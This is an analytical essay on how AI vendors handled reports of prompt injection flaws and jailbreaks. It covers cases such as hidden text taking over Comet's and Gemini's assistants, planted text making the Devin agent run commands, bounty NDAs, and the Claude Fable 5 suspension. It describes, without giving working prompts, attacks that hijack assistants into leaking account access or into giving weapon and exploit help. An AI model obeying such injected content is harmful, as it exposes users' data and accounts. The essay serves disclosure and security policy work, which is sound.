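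The clearest example of a repair that did not hold involves Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that can act on a user's behalf. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes another browser, were comparing their own AI assistant with others. They found that a comment on an ordinary web page could take control of Comet's assistant when the user asked for a summary. In their demonstration, the assistant gave away what an attacker needed to take over the user's Perplexity account.

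In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe reporting a flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Two days later, Perplexity acknowledged it and put in a first fix. They retested the next day, found the fix incomplete, and sent more details. On 11 August they gave a week's notice of publication. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August, so they published on 20 August. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and Chaikin and Sahib reported it again.

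Brave has a commercial interest in showing that a rival's browser is unsafe, and the dates come only from Brave. But its account also includes its own mistake of saying the flaw appeared to be patched when it wasn't. That mistake is easy to make when an attack still works only occasionally, and Chaikin and Sahib do not say how many times they tried it.

Microsoft's first fix for EchoLeak was also inadequate, but Microsoft discovered the remaining problems itself, whereas the finder had to discover those in Comet. A finder who accepted Perplexity's first fix and moved on would have thought the flaw had been resolved in two days.

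Brave found another way to mislead Comet's assistant in the autumn. According to Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), it reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October, gave notice of publication the next day and published on 21 October. The post also covers a similar flaw in Fellou, another AI browser, which Brave had reported on 20 August. Neither timeline includes a reply or a fix. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, read the post the day it came out. Willison (2025) could not tell from it whether either company had done anything, and neither could readers deciding whether to use one of these browsers.

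### Why did Google fix three Gemini flaws and decline another?

The security company Tenable found flaws in three parts of Gemini, Google's AI assistant: an assistant for Google's cloud customers, a personalised search feature and a browsing tool. Attackers could have used them to steal data or, in one case, to get at a customer's cloud services. Google had fixed all three by the end of September 2025, and nobody reported any theft, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025).

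The second report came from another security company, FireTail, whose researcher Viktor Markopoulos found that Gemini would read text that users could not see on screen. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, which he published as vict0ni, describes an attack using a calendar invitation. The user sees an ordinary meeting, while Gemini describes a different one, with a false organiser and a link chosen by the attacker. The user does not have to accept the invitation for this to work. In another demonstration, described by Android Authority, hidden text led Gemini to recommend a malicious website as a place to buy a cheap phone.

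FireTail reported the Gemini flaw to Google on 18 September, according to BeyondMachines, and Google declined to act. Google's reasons, quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, were that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (tricking a person instead of breaking into a system) and that a change would not make users less prone to such tricks.

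The decision fits Google's rules at the time, under which hidden text alone was not enough and also had to change the victim's account or property. FireTail's calendar demonstration changed what Gemini told the user about a meeting, which is not obviously a change to the account. Tenable, by contrast, could point to data that an attacker could have stolen.

Google had a better reason for not classing the behaviour as a security bug than for leaving it unfixed. People who suspect a trick can usually inspect the original message, but here the original invitation looks harmless and the false details come from the assistant that the user trusts to read it. The same BGR report lists ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude as resistant to the technique, and DeepSeek and Grok as vulnerable along with Gemini. If three competitors could resist it, a defence was evidently practical. It would have blocked one especially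 convincing form of social engineering, though others would have remained.

Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Boucher and colleagues told the makers of several commercial language-processing models about a similar weakness, which involved altering text in a way a reader would not notice. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. Most of those products were not assistants with access to anyone's calendar, so the companies may have seen little risk in ignoring the report.

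### What happened to the unanswered reports?

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, provided the widest set of comparable cases. In August 2025 he published 29 posts on his blog, Embrace The Red, mostly about coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. He announced the series in *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), where he wrote that every coding agent he had reviewed had vulnerabilities and that he had reported them all privately. Many vendors fixed theirs quickly, some within days. Others ignored him for months, and a few stopped replying.

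Cognition's handling of a flaw in its AI agent Devin was one of the worst cases. Rehberger spent $500 testing Devin and found that an attacker could use planted text to make it run commands. He told Cognition on 6 April 2025, and the company acknowledged the report within days. But it didn't answer his questions about a fix or a joint publication date for more than 120 days, according to *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* (2025). He published his findings on 6 August.

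Cognition gave Rehberger no reason. It had a suitable channel for reports, since its *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025) invites finders to email a description of the problem, steps to reproduce it and an explanation of its impact. Rehberger partly excuses vendors in general because some seemed unsure what to do about prompt injection, but he also points out that they kept adding riskier features in the meantime.

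xAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report in October 2025. His email contained screenshots of several dangerous answers, including partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. xAI may have read the report and quietly blocked the method, but neither Barton-Cooper nor the public had any way to learn this from the company.

He also had little means of putting pressure on xAI. Rehberger could publish his tests of Devin, and any competent reader could repeat them. But publishing a working jailbreak for chemical weapons would have given it to the people he wanted to stop. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave made the case public in August 2026, ten months later, they left out the method, so outsiders had to take his word for how serious it was. In the earlier model, *p* was low because the flaw was dangerous, whereas a finder with a trivial jailbreak can at least post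 it for everyone to try.

Personal contacts help somewhat. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get a finding noticed. Gleave's organisation tests models for several large developers, and those developers listen to it. But they also dispute its severity ratings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not promise to act on any particular result.

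Google has at least explained why it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. It has said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so individual reports are not the right way to handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic and, as described earlier, think a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if Google is right that repairs take a long time, the engineers working on them would still benefit from knowing which attacks currently succeed.

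### What separated the flaws that vendors fixed?

| Product and effect | Reported | Vendor's answer | Fix | Made public | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot leaks company data | January 2025 | Accepted the report and issued a CVE identifier | First attempt in April, complete by June | 11 June 2025 | Only by repeating the attack |
| Cursor runs an attacker's code | 7 July 2025 | Accepted the report | 8 July | After the patch | Yes, by comparing versions |
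| Comet gives away account access | 25 July 2025 | Acknowledged it in two days | First attempt on 27 July, still incomplete after publication | 20 August 2025 | Yes, and Brave's retests found gaps |
| Gemini repeats hidden false details | 18 September 2025 | Declined it as social engineering | None planned | Early October 2025 | No fix to check |
| Devin runs an attacker's commands | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged it, then stopped answering | None announced to the finder | 6 August 2025 | No announced fix to check |
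| xAI model explains how to make weapons | October 2025 | Sent an automated reply | Unknown | August 2026, without the method | No |

Companies evidently did not need an actual victim before responding to a report. Microsoft knew of no attacks that used EchoLeak, and the finders of CoSnitch saw no sign of any either. A response was more likely when the finder could name who would lose something if the flaw were exploited. A company using Copilot would lose its files, and a Cursor user would lose control of a computer. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the eventual victims are strangers. Devin is an exception, because its customers had plenty to lose and Cognition still stopped responding.

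A repeatable demonstration seems necessary but not enough to get a vendor to act. Brave had one for Comet, and Perplexity responded in two days. FireTail also had one, but Google objected to how the flaw was categorized, without disputing the facts.

The burden of fixing a flaw explains more. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first 15 of Rehberger's posts and noticed that the unfixed flaws were mostly ones where a fix would have made the tool much less useful. An agent that browses the web and runs commands without asking is convenient and dangerous for the same reasons. In the earlier model, *c* includes all the functions the product would lose.

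Yet flaws in GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, which also run commands, received CVE identifiers. The difference may be that these two tools already asked the user to approve risky actions and Rehberger had found ways around that step, so the vendors had an existing safeguard to fix. Willison describes Devin as having no protection at all against this kind of attack, so Cognition would have had to design a safeguard and persuade customers to put up with it.

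This also explains how Microsoft could repair EchoLeak without fixing the underlying weakness. Gruss blamed the basic design of agents, which process trusted instructions and untrusted text together, and he thought the lasting remedy was a redesign. Microsoft could still block the route by which the data escaped, using ordinary security engineering that vendors know how to do. A jailbreak has no comparable route to block, because the harmful content is in the model's answer itself.

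Press attention mattered less than one might expect, at least after publication. Microsoft and Cursor finished their fixes before the public heard about the flaws. Google's refusal drew alarmed headlines, but the same articles reported that it had no plans to change Gemini. Rehberger wanted publicity to put pressure on slow vendors, and the series' website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), lists accountability for unresponsive companies among its aims. His later conference paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), still describes responses as ranging from rapid fixes to delayed or absent ones.

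The *threat* of publicity may have done more, as it does in ordinary software, but we can't separate its effect from other causes in these cases. Microsoft knew that Aim planned to publish, and Perplexity eventually knew that its own flaw would be made public. Publication may also influence companies other than the one at fault. Sahib claims in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas. However, OpenAI would have had reason to consider such measures anyway, and Sahib is not a neutral judge of Brave's influence. Aim likewise said it published EchoLeak in the hope that other vendors with the same weakness "will wake up".

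### Why can't these cases give a success rate?

The public usually learns about a report because the finder decides to publish it, and that decision depends on how the vendor behaved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vendors receive 1,000 reports, fix 700 and ignore 300. If frustrated finders publish half of the ignored reports and satisfied finders publish a tenth of the fixed ones, the public sees 150 ignored reports and 70 fixed ones, so vendors appear to ignore 68% of reports instead of 30%.

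Published cases can just as easily understate how often vendors ignore reports. If finders publish half of the fixed cases, because the vendor has agreed and nobody is at risk, but only a tenth of the ignored ones, the public sees 350 fixed cases and 30 ignored ones. Vendors then appear to ignore about 8% of reports. Barton-Cooper's experience suggests that the most dangerous unfixed flaws may be especially likely to stay unpublished, and secrecy agreements in private bounties can hide both good and bad outcomes.

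Most of these finders also had a commercial interest in publicity. Aim, FireTail and Tenable are security companies, and Brave makes a competing browser. An impressive discovery advertises the company that made it, which supports the idea that reputation motivates finders but also means they will tend to publish dramatic flaws in famous products. They also look for flaws that attackers could exploit. None of them reported anything like a health assistant that approves dangerous doses, so their cases reveal little about how vendors treat behavioural flaws that involve no attack.

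Rehberger's series is less vulnerable to this problem because he published fixed and unfixed flaws on the same schedule. It comes closest to a sample that does not depend on whether the flaws were fixed. But he chose the products, and vendors may treat a well-known researcher better than a stranger. They may also treat him worse if they expect him to publish regardless of how they respond.

Embrace The Red's headlines give only a partial count of fixes. In its *Wrap Up*, two of the 29 titles include a CVE identifier and two others include the word "Fixed". Willison's list of the first 15 posts adds a CVE identifier to a Cursor flaw and the word "Fixed" to one in Amp, another coding agent. That brings the total to six, but a vendor can repair a flaw without the title mentioning it, and an identifier does not prove that a repair worked.

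Rehberger's posts also show that private reports may overlap. One post describes an ordinary programming mistake in a file-access tool from Anthropic, which a second researcher, Elad Beber, had reported independently. A count of published accounts could therefore include the same flaw twice and miss a flaw that many people reported but nobody wrote about.

Vendors' advisories fill part of the gap, because a company like Microsoft can record a flaw even if the finder never writes about it. But they cover only the reports that a vendor accepts. Google had no reason to issue an advisory for behaviour it did not regard as a security bug, and the public would probably never have heard of FireTail's report if FireTail had not published it.

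## How do bounties, secrecy agreements and legal risk change the norm?

If Barton-Cooper had taken his jailbreak to a private bounty instead of xAI's safety address, he might have earned tens of thousands of dollars, but he would have needed the vendor's permission to tell anyone about it, even after a fix. OpenAI and Anthropic offer bounties on these terms for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. Publishing such a jailbreak could be disastrous, but outsiders also have good reason to ask whether anyone has dealt with it.

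### What does a private bounty buy?

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt made the model answer all five of its biology questions. OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 in July 2026. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that forbids them to reveal what they learn. The program's disclosure rule was one sentence: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI had used the same sentence for a similar bounty in 2025.

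Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but without express consent they may not reveal the test questions or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". A finder therefore could not list a discovery on a CV without that consent. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit "without further obligation to Participant", so it could write a paper about the discovery without naming the finder.

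The payment has to make up for this lost credit. The NDA also removes the threat of publication, and neither company's terms include a date after which the finder may speak. The vendor may still act because somebody outside the programme might find the same jailbreak.

The finder of a jailbreak this dangerous could hardly have published the method even without an NDA. But the NDA also takes away the right to make a short factual statement, such as "I broke this model in March and it was still broken in June," which can inform readers without helping an attacker. In June 2026 Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, wrote on X about Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. He said that within a few hours his team had a jailbreak that got malicious answers to single questions (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Readers learned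 roughly how long the safeguards had lasted, but not how to defeat them. A member of Anthropic's private bounty program would need permission to write the same post.

Some potential finders say the terms put them off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe comments about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty on the forum Hacker News. Users objected that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One found the subject appealing but thought an NDA "a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many capable people stay away.

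### Why keep a jailbreak secret after the fix?

When the curl project publishes a bug, its users can protect themselves by installing the corrected version. Publishing a working jailbreak that gets a model to help build a biological weapon mostly helps attackers, because the potential victims have no update to install.

A fix by one vendor does not remove the risk either, because the same technique may work on other vendors' models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Gleave's organisation tested four leading models under identical conditions and found no universal jailbreaks in two of them and hundreds in the other two. If a finder published a technique as soon as the first vendor had blocked it, an attacker could try it on a weaker model. This is a good reason for Anthropic to keep even resolved jailbreaks confidential.

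It is an equally good reason to let the finder warn the other vendors, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave think current agreements leave it unclear whether finders may do so. They propose narrower NDAs, which would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected vendors. Deciding what counts as general would be difficult, because a skilled reader might reconstruct a jailbreak from a one-line description. The finder and the vendor could agree on the wording beforehand, as long as the vendor could not refuse every version.

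Anthropic has already loosened one secrecy rule along these lines. Selected companies had been using its Mythos model since April 2026 to look for software vulnerabilities. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that in May Anthropic reversed its earlier position and let these companies warn others who might have the same vulnerabilities. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* quotes Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, who argued that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. The findings concerned other companies' software rather than flaws in Mythos, so sharing them was less embarrassing for Anthropic. Still, the change shows that a vendor can write exceptions for people who need a warning.

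### What happened to Claude Fable 5?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

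Amazon took the finding to the US government. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* says Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Miami Herald (2026) says that on 12 June Amazon engineers gave a report to the Commerce Department. These accounts are compatible if the calls came before the report.

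It is less clear why Amazon reported to the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and could easily have contacted it directly. But IBTimes UK mentions a source who suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, in which case reporting to the government was natural. Amazon told Axios that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Axios does not describe Amazon reporting privately to Anthropic and giving it time for a fix.

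Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, without providing details of the threat. A letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5:30 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees, from using the models, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

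Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic described it as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing it. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Moussouris, who had helped Microsoft drop the word "responsible" in 2010. She thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

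Anthropic later tested the finding on other models. Several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all the models it tried, at least eight, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic was testing a finding about its own product during a dispute. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also describes the jailbreak as minor at most, but acknowledges that Techzine knew little about the specifics.

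The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

Anthropic had therefore made its product somewhat worse to stop behaviour it considered routine defensive work. The repair was worth making even if the flaw was trivial, because Anthropic stood to lose the whole product, not just some of its reputation. Finders may conclude that calling officials in Washington works faster than reporting to the vendor. But an official who must decide within a day has little time to compare models, and a competitor could use the same route to get a rival's product withdrawn.

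### What did Anthropic change afterwards?

In the post announcing the end of the controls, Anthropic also announced a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe are much closer to Anthropic's rules for ordinary bugs than to those of its biological bounty.

| | Ordinary bugs | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Universal biological jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
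| Who can report | The public | The public | Accepted applicants |
| Payment | Yes | None | Up to $35,000 |
| NDA | None in the rules | None | Required |
| Publication | After Anthropic's written confirmation | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Only with express consent |
| Telling other vendors | Allowed | Allowed | Not clearly allowed |

Even the open programme gives Anthropic a say over when a finder publishes, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no deadline in its terms, so a finder could wait a long time. They could end the arrangement and publish, but might then lose the company's goodwill and any protection its rules gave them.

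Anthropic also drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic bases the level on a sum of four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
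- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Graders may raise the calculated level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The comparison is sensible, but the result depends on who chooses the other tools, and a vendor has an interest in finding one that does as well as its own model. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon finding would also rate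 zero.

A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the maximum score. Posting a jailbreak on X can therefore give it a higher severity rating than reporting it privately. The higher rating accurately reflects the immediate danger, since more people can use a public jailbreak. But if vendors use the rating to decide which reports to answer first, finders who report privately will wait longer, which weakens their incentive to do so. Vendors could avoid this by keeping two ratings, one for the current danger and one for the danger if the technique leaked.

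The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a similar scale for use across vendors. The scale groups four scores under severity and likelihood, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. It also says a score of zero does not mean a vendor should ignore the jailbreak.

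### Did outside pressure open the cyber channel?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly than biological ones because of outside pressure, and that severity has little to do with it. The timing supports them. Anthropic announced the cyber programme as it got its product back, and the programme covers only the model that the government had restricted. An earlier invitation-only bounty, in 2024, covered both cyber and biological jailbreaks, with a top reward of $15,000 (Axios, *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, 2024).

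But the open terms are older than the dispute. In February 2025, Anthropic was already telling people who found ordinary bugs that it supported their right to publish and would never stop them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. It repeated both promises in May 2026, a month before Fable 5 came out. Neither set of rules covered jailbreaks, and the government's action may explain why Anthropic extended these terms to one class of jailbreak that summer.

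Severity may also matter more than Barton-Cooper and Gleave allow, if it includes how well people can defend themselves. When a jailbroken model finds a hole in a program, the program's maker can repair it, but nobody can repair the human body's weakness to a pathogen in the same way. This argument works better for jailbreaks used to find vulnerabilities than for other cyber jailbreaks, because publishing a jailbreak that gets a model to write ransomware would give defenders much less to repair.

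OpenAI is a rough comparison. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI kept the NDA on its biological bounty, and its public safety bounty still excludes jailbreaks. This suggests that mild pressure is not enough, but it doesn't refute the pressure theory, because a request is much weaker than an export order. The evidence best supports the conclusion that the crisis determined when Anthropic opened the channel, and that the company's older rules made that easy. We can't tell from one company's decision how much severity mattered.

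### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

In both private bounties, the company that built the model also grades the jailbreak. Anthropic uses an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". A finder who disagrees with the grade cannot show the jailbreak to an independent expert without permission, because the NDA covers it whether or not Anthropic pays.

Disputes are hard to settle even when the finder has not signed a secrecy agreement. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes a researcher who published a claimed jailbreak soon after the model's June launch. Anthropic replied that the technique did not defeat the model's safety systems. Neither side had fully disclosed the technical details, so readers could not tell who was right.

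Vendors have a motive to rate flaws as less severe than they are, but they sometimes announce their own failures. In February 2025 Anthropic invited attacks on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by new classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers took part and that four teams shared $55,000 for universal, nearly universal or multiple jailbreaks. Admitting these failures was fairly easy for Anthropic, since it was testing a defence and could present each break as a lesson.

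*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* provides a better check because an outside group ran the test. FAR.AI built 1,500 attacks for each model from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on over three-quarters of harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or hacking. It found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while searches costing more than $14,200 found none in either of the other two.

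The two models that withstood the attacks come from the companies with NDA-bound bounties, and the other two come from companies that exclude jailbreaks from their formal programmes. This fits poorly with the view that secrecy makes vendors complacent, but the bounties may not have caused the difference, since a company that spends money on safeguards is also likely to spend it on testing them. FAR.AI also calls its method basic, and stronger attacks have succeeded. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak in the earlier GPT-5.5 within six hours, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention another that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

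There are two main proposals for grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want vendors to publish their rubrics and let finders appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the vendor would publish how often it did so. CNAS, a Washington think tank, wants two government agencies to reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other vendors' models and then grade it. The first proposal would be quicker to introduce, but it depends on the vendors' cooperation. The second would have helped in the Fable case, where the government acted before anyone had agreed on what Amazon had found.

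### Does fear of liability discourage records?

A vendor may prefer not to know about a jailbreak if somebody could sue over the harm it caused. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a risk "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They suggest that this gives vendors a reason not to acknowledge reports.

The main evidence cited for companies' concern about liability is their political response to SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and later withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic opposed it from the start. This shows that liability matters to the companies, but not that it affects how they respond to vulnerability reports.

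The argument is also a stronger reason not to open a channel than not to reply to a report already received. Once Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI, both he and the company had a record, and the automated reply helped show that the message had arrived. A jury might think worse of a vendor that ignored a specific warning than of one that tried to fix the problem. A company with no channel for jailbreaks receives fewer such warnings. Liability could therefore help explain why so few vendors invite these reports, although the cost of checking them would explain it too.

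### What legal risks do finders run?

To find a jailbreak, a tester usually has to ask a model for something the vendor's usage policy forbids. The most likely penalty is a closed account, and the tester may then lose the conversation history that proves the flaw.

Criminal charges are much less likely for someone who only types prompts. The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), people generally do not break this law by using access they already have for a forbidden purpose. A finder who enters another customer's account to demonstrate a prompt injection is at greater legal risk. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but testing for bias or bad medical advice may not count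 as security research.

Copyright law adds another uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Security researchers have an exemption, but in 2024 the US copyright authorities refused a separate one for research on bias and similar problems in generative AI. They thought the obstacle was the platforms' control over access, which an exemption would not change.

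A vendor's safe harbour directly addresses researchers' legal risk if it covers the right kind of testing. Anthropic promises not to sue people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its disclosure policy. But that policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so someone who emails Anthropic a jailbreak, as the company invites people to do, cannot be sure that the promise covers them. Suing someone who had accepted that invitation would embarrass Anthropic, but a cautious university lawyer might want a firmer assurance.

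In January 2026 HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can make to AI researchers. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action and make limited exceptions to their terms of service, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They also agree to support a researcher if someone else sues over authorised work. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so if a shop's chatbot runs on another company's model, a tester may need promises from both. The entry for this safe harbour was blank in the May 2026 version of Anthropic's HackerOne rules, which doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had declined to adopt it.

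### Why post a jailbreak on social media?

Someone who finds a jailbreak can post it on X without an application or NDA and get credit the same day. The developer may also respond publicly, as Anthropic did when it disputed a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers post on X rather than sign an indefinite NDA, though they don't say how many.

Research on motives suggests why cash rewards may not change the norm. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed dozens of people who attack language models and found that their main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about harm. Anthropic's 2025 challenge is consistent with this finding. It paid $55,000 in rewards, or about $160 per participant, for an average of almost 900 chats each. Most participants earned nothing, though some may have been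 hoping for a large prize.

People who jailbreak models for fun usually want to show somebody the result. The audience on X tends to admire a clever jailbreak, as Bugtraq's readers once admired a clever exploit, so disapproval from vendors has little effect. The private bounties offer no such audience, since participants are not even allowed to name one another. A higher reward will attract some of these hobbyists and may help bounties compete with black-market buyers. Anthropic has named the black market as a danger if legitimate channels pay too little.

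Vendors learn from public posts, and one stated aim of Anthropic's bounty is to encourage people to report jailbreaks that are already circulating. But by then attackers have had the same chance to read them. A narrower NDA would let a finder post, after the fix, that they had broken a particular model and how long the vendor had taken to respond, without publishing the prompt.

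## When should an AI flaw be made public?

A finder who has reported a flaw privately still has to decide when to publish it. In ordinary software the usual limit is 90 days, which Google's Project Zero popularized. This gives the vendor time to write and distribute a patch, on the assumption that the bug will probably stay secret for most of that time. In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic both announced that they would move to 30 days for at least some bugs. AI products raise a separate problem because the vendor may not have a fix within 30 or 90 days, or ever.

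### What is the 90-day deadline for?

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019) reports in its FAQ that vendors often took over six months to fix bugs and never fixed some of them. Google (2010) set a limit of 60 days for critical bugs, arguing that after that time users are better off knowing enough to protect themselves, for instance by disabling the affected service. Google lengthened the limit to 90 days in February 2015.

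From 2021 until November 2026, Google's Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule. If the vendor released a patch within 90 days, the team waited another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users could install it. If the vendor missed the deadline, the team published on day 90. The *90+30 policy* also allowed 14 extra days for a vendor that had nearly finished its patch, and set a 7-day deadline for bugs attackers were already using.

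Vendors mostly kept to these limits. The team counted 1,927 bugs from February 2015 to July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) of them within 90 days and another 238 within the extension, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. Google made an exception and extended the deadline in only ten of about 2,100 cases, including the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processor chips, for which it allowed 216 days.

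An earlier, higher figure is less informative. Google (2015) announced that vendors had fixed 95% of one group of bugs within 90 days. The group included only bugs that Project Zero had reported and vendors had fixed since October 2014, about four and a half months earlier, so it left out most slow repairs.

The long-run record shows that 90 days is usually enough, but it can't show how much the deadline sped vendors up. Project Zero says one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, which fits Arora and colleagues' finding that publication makes vendors respond faster. It also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over ones without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for bugs that other people reported.

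### Why did 90 days start to look too long?

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports an argument by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, that AI tools have undermined all four assumptions behind the 90-day disclosure window. He thinks the window depends on assuming that the finder is probably the only person who knows about the bug, that anyone else who finds it will also take their time, that the vendor has a comfortable head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a published patch into an attack.

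His examples all concern ordinary software. In April 2026 he reported that an online store let anyone complete a purchase without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Later he used a language model to turn the published patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. In his last example, the finder of a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag had agreed to a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions, but within hours other people who had found the same class of flaw published it. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

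Anand chose these cases to make his point, so they don't show how common they are. Many people would look for a way to get free goods from a shop, with or without AI, and a less experienced attacker might need longer than 30 minutes. But organisations that see far more reports describe the same trend. Google's 15-fold rise in duplicate reports is one sign of it, although duplicates would also rise with the total number of reports. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as saying that it sees more rediscovery as models improve.

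A small increase in the daily chance of rediscovery makes a long embargo much less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody else has a 0.5% chance of finding a bug on any given day. The bug then has a 64% chance of staying secret for 90 days. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 2%, the bug has a 16% chance of staying secret for a 90-day embargo and a 55% chance for a 30-day one.

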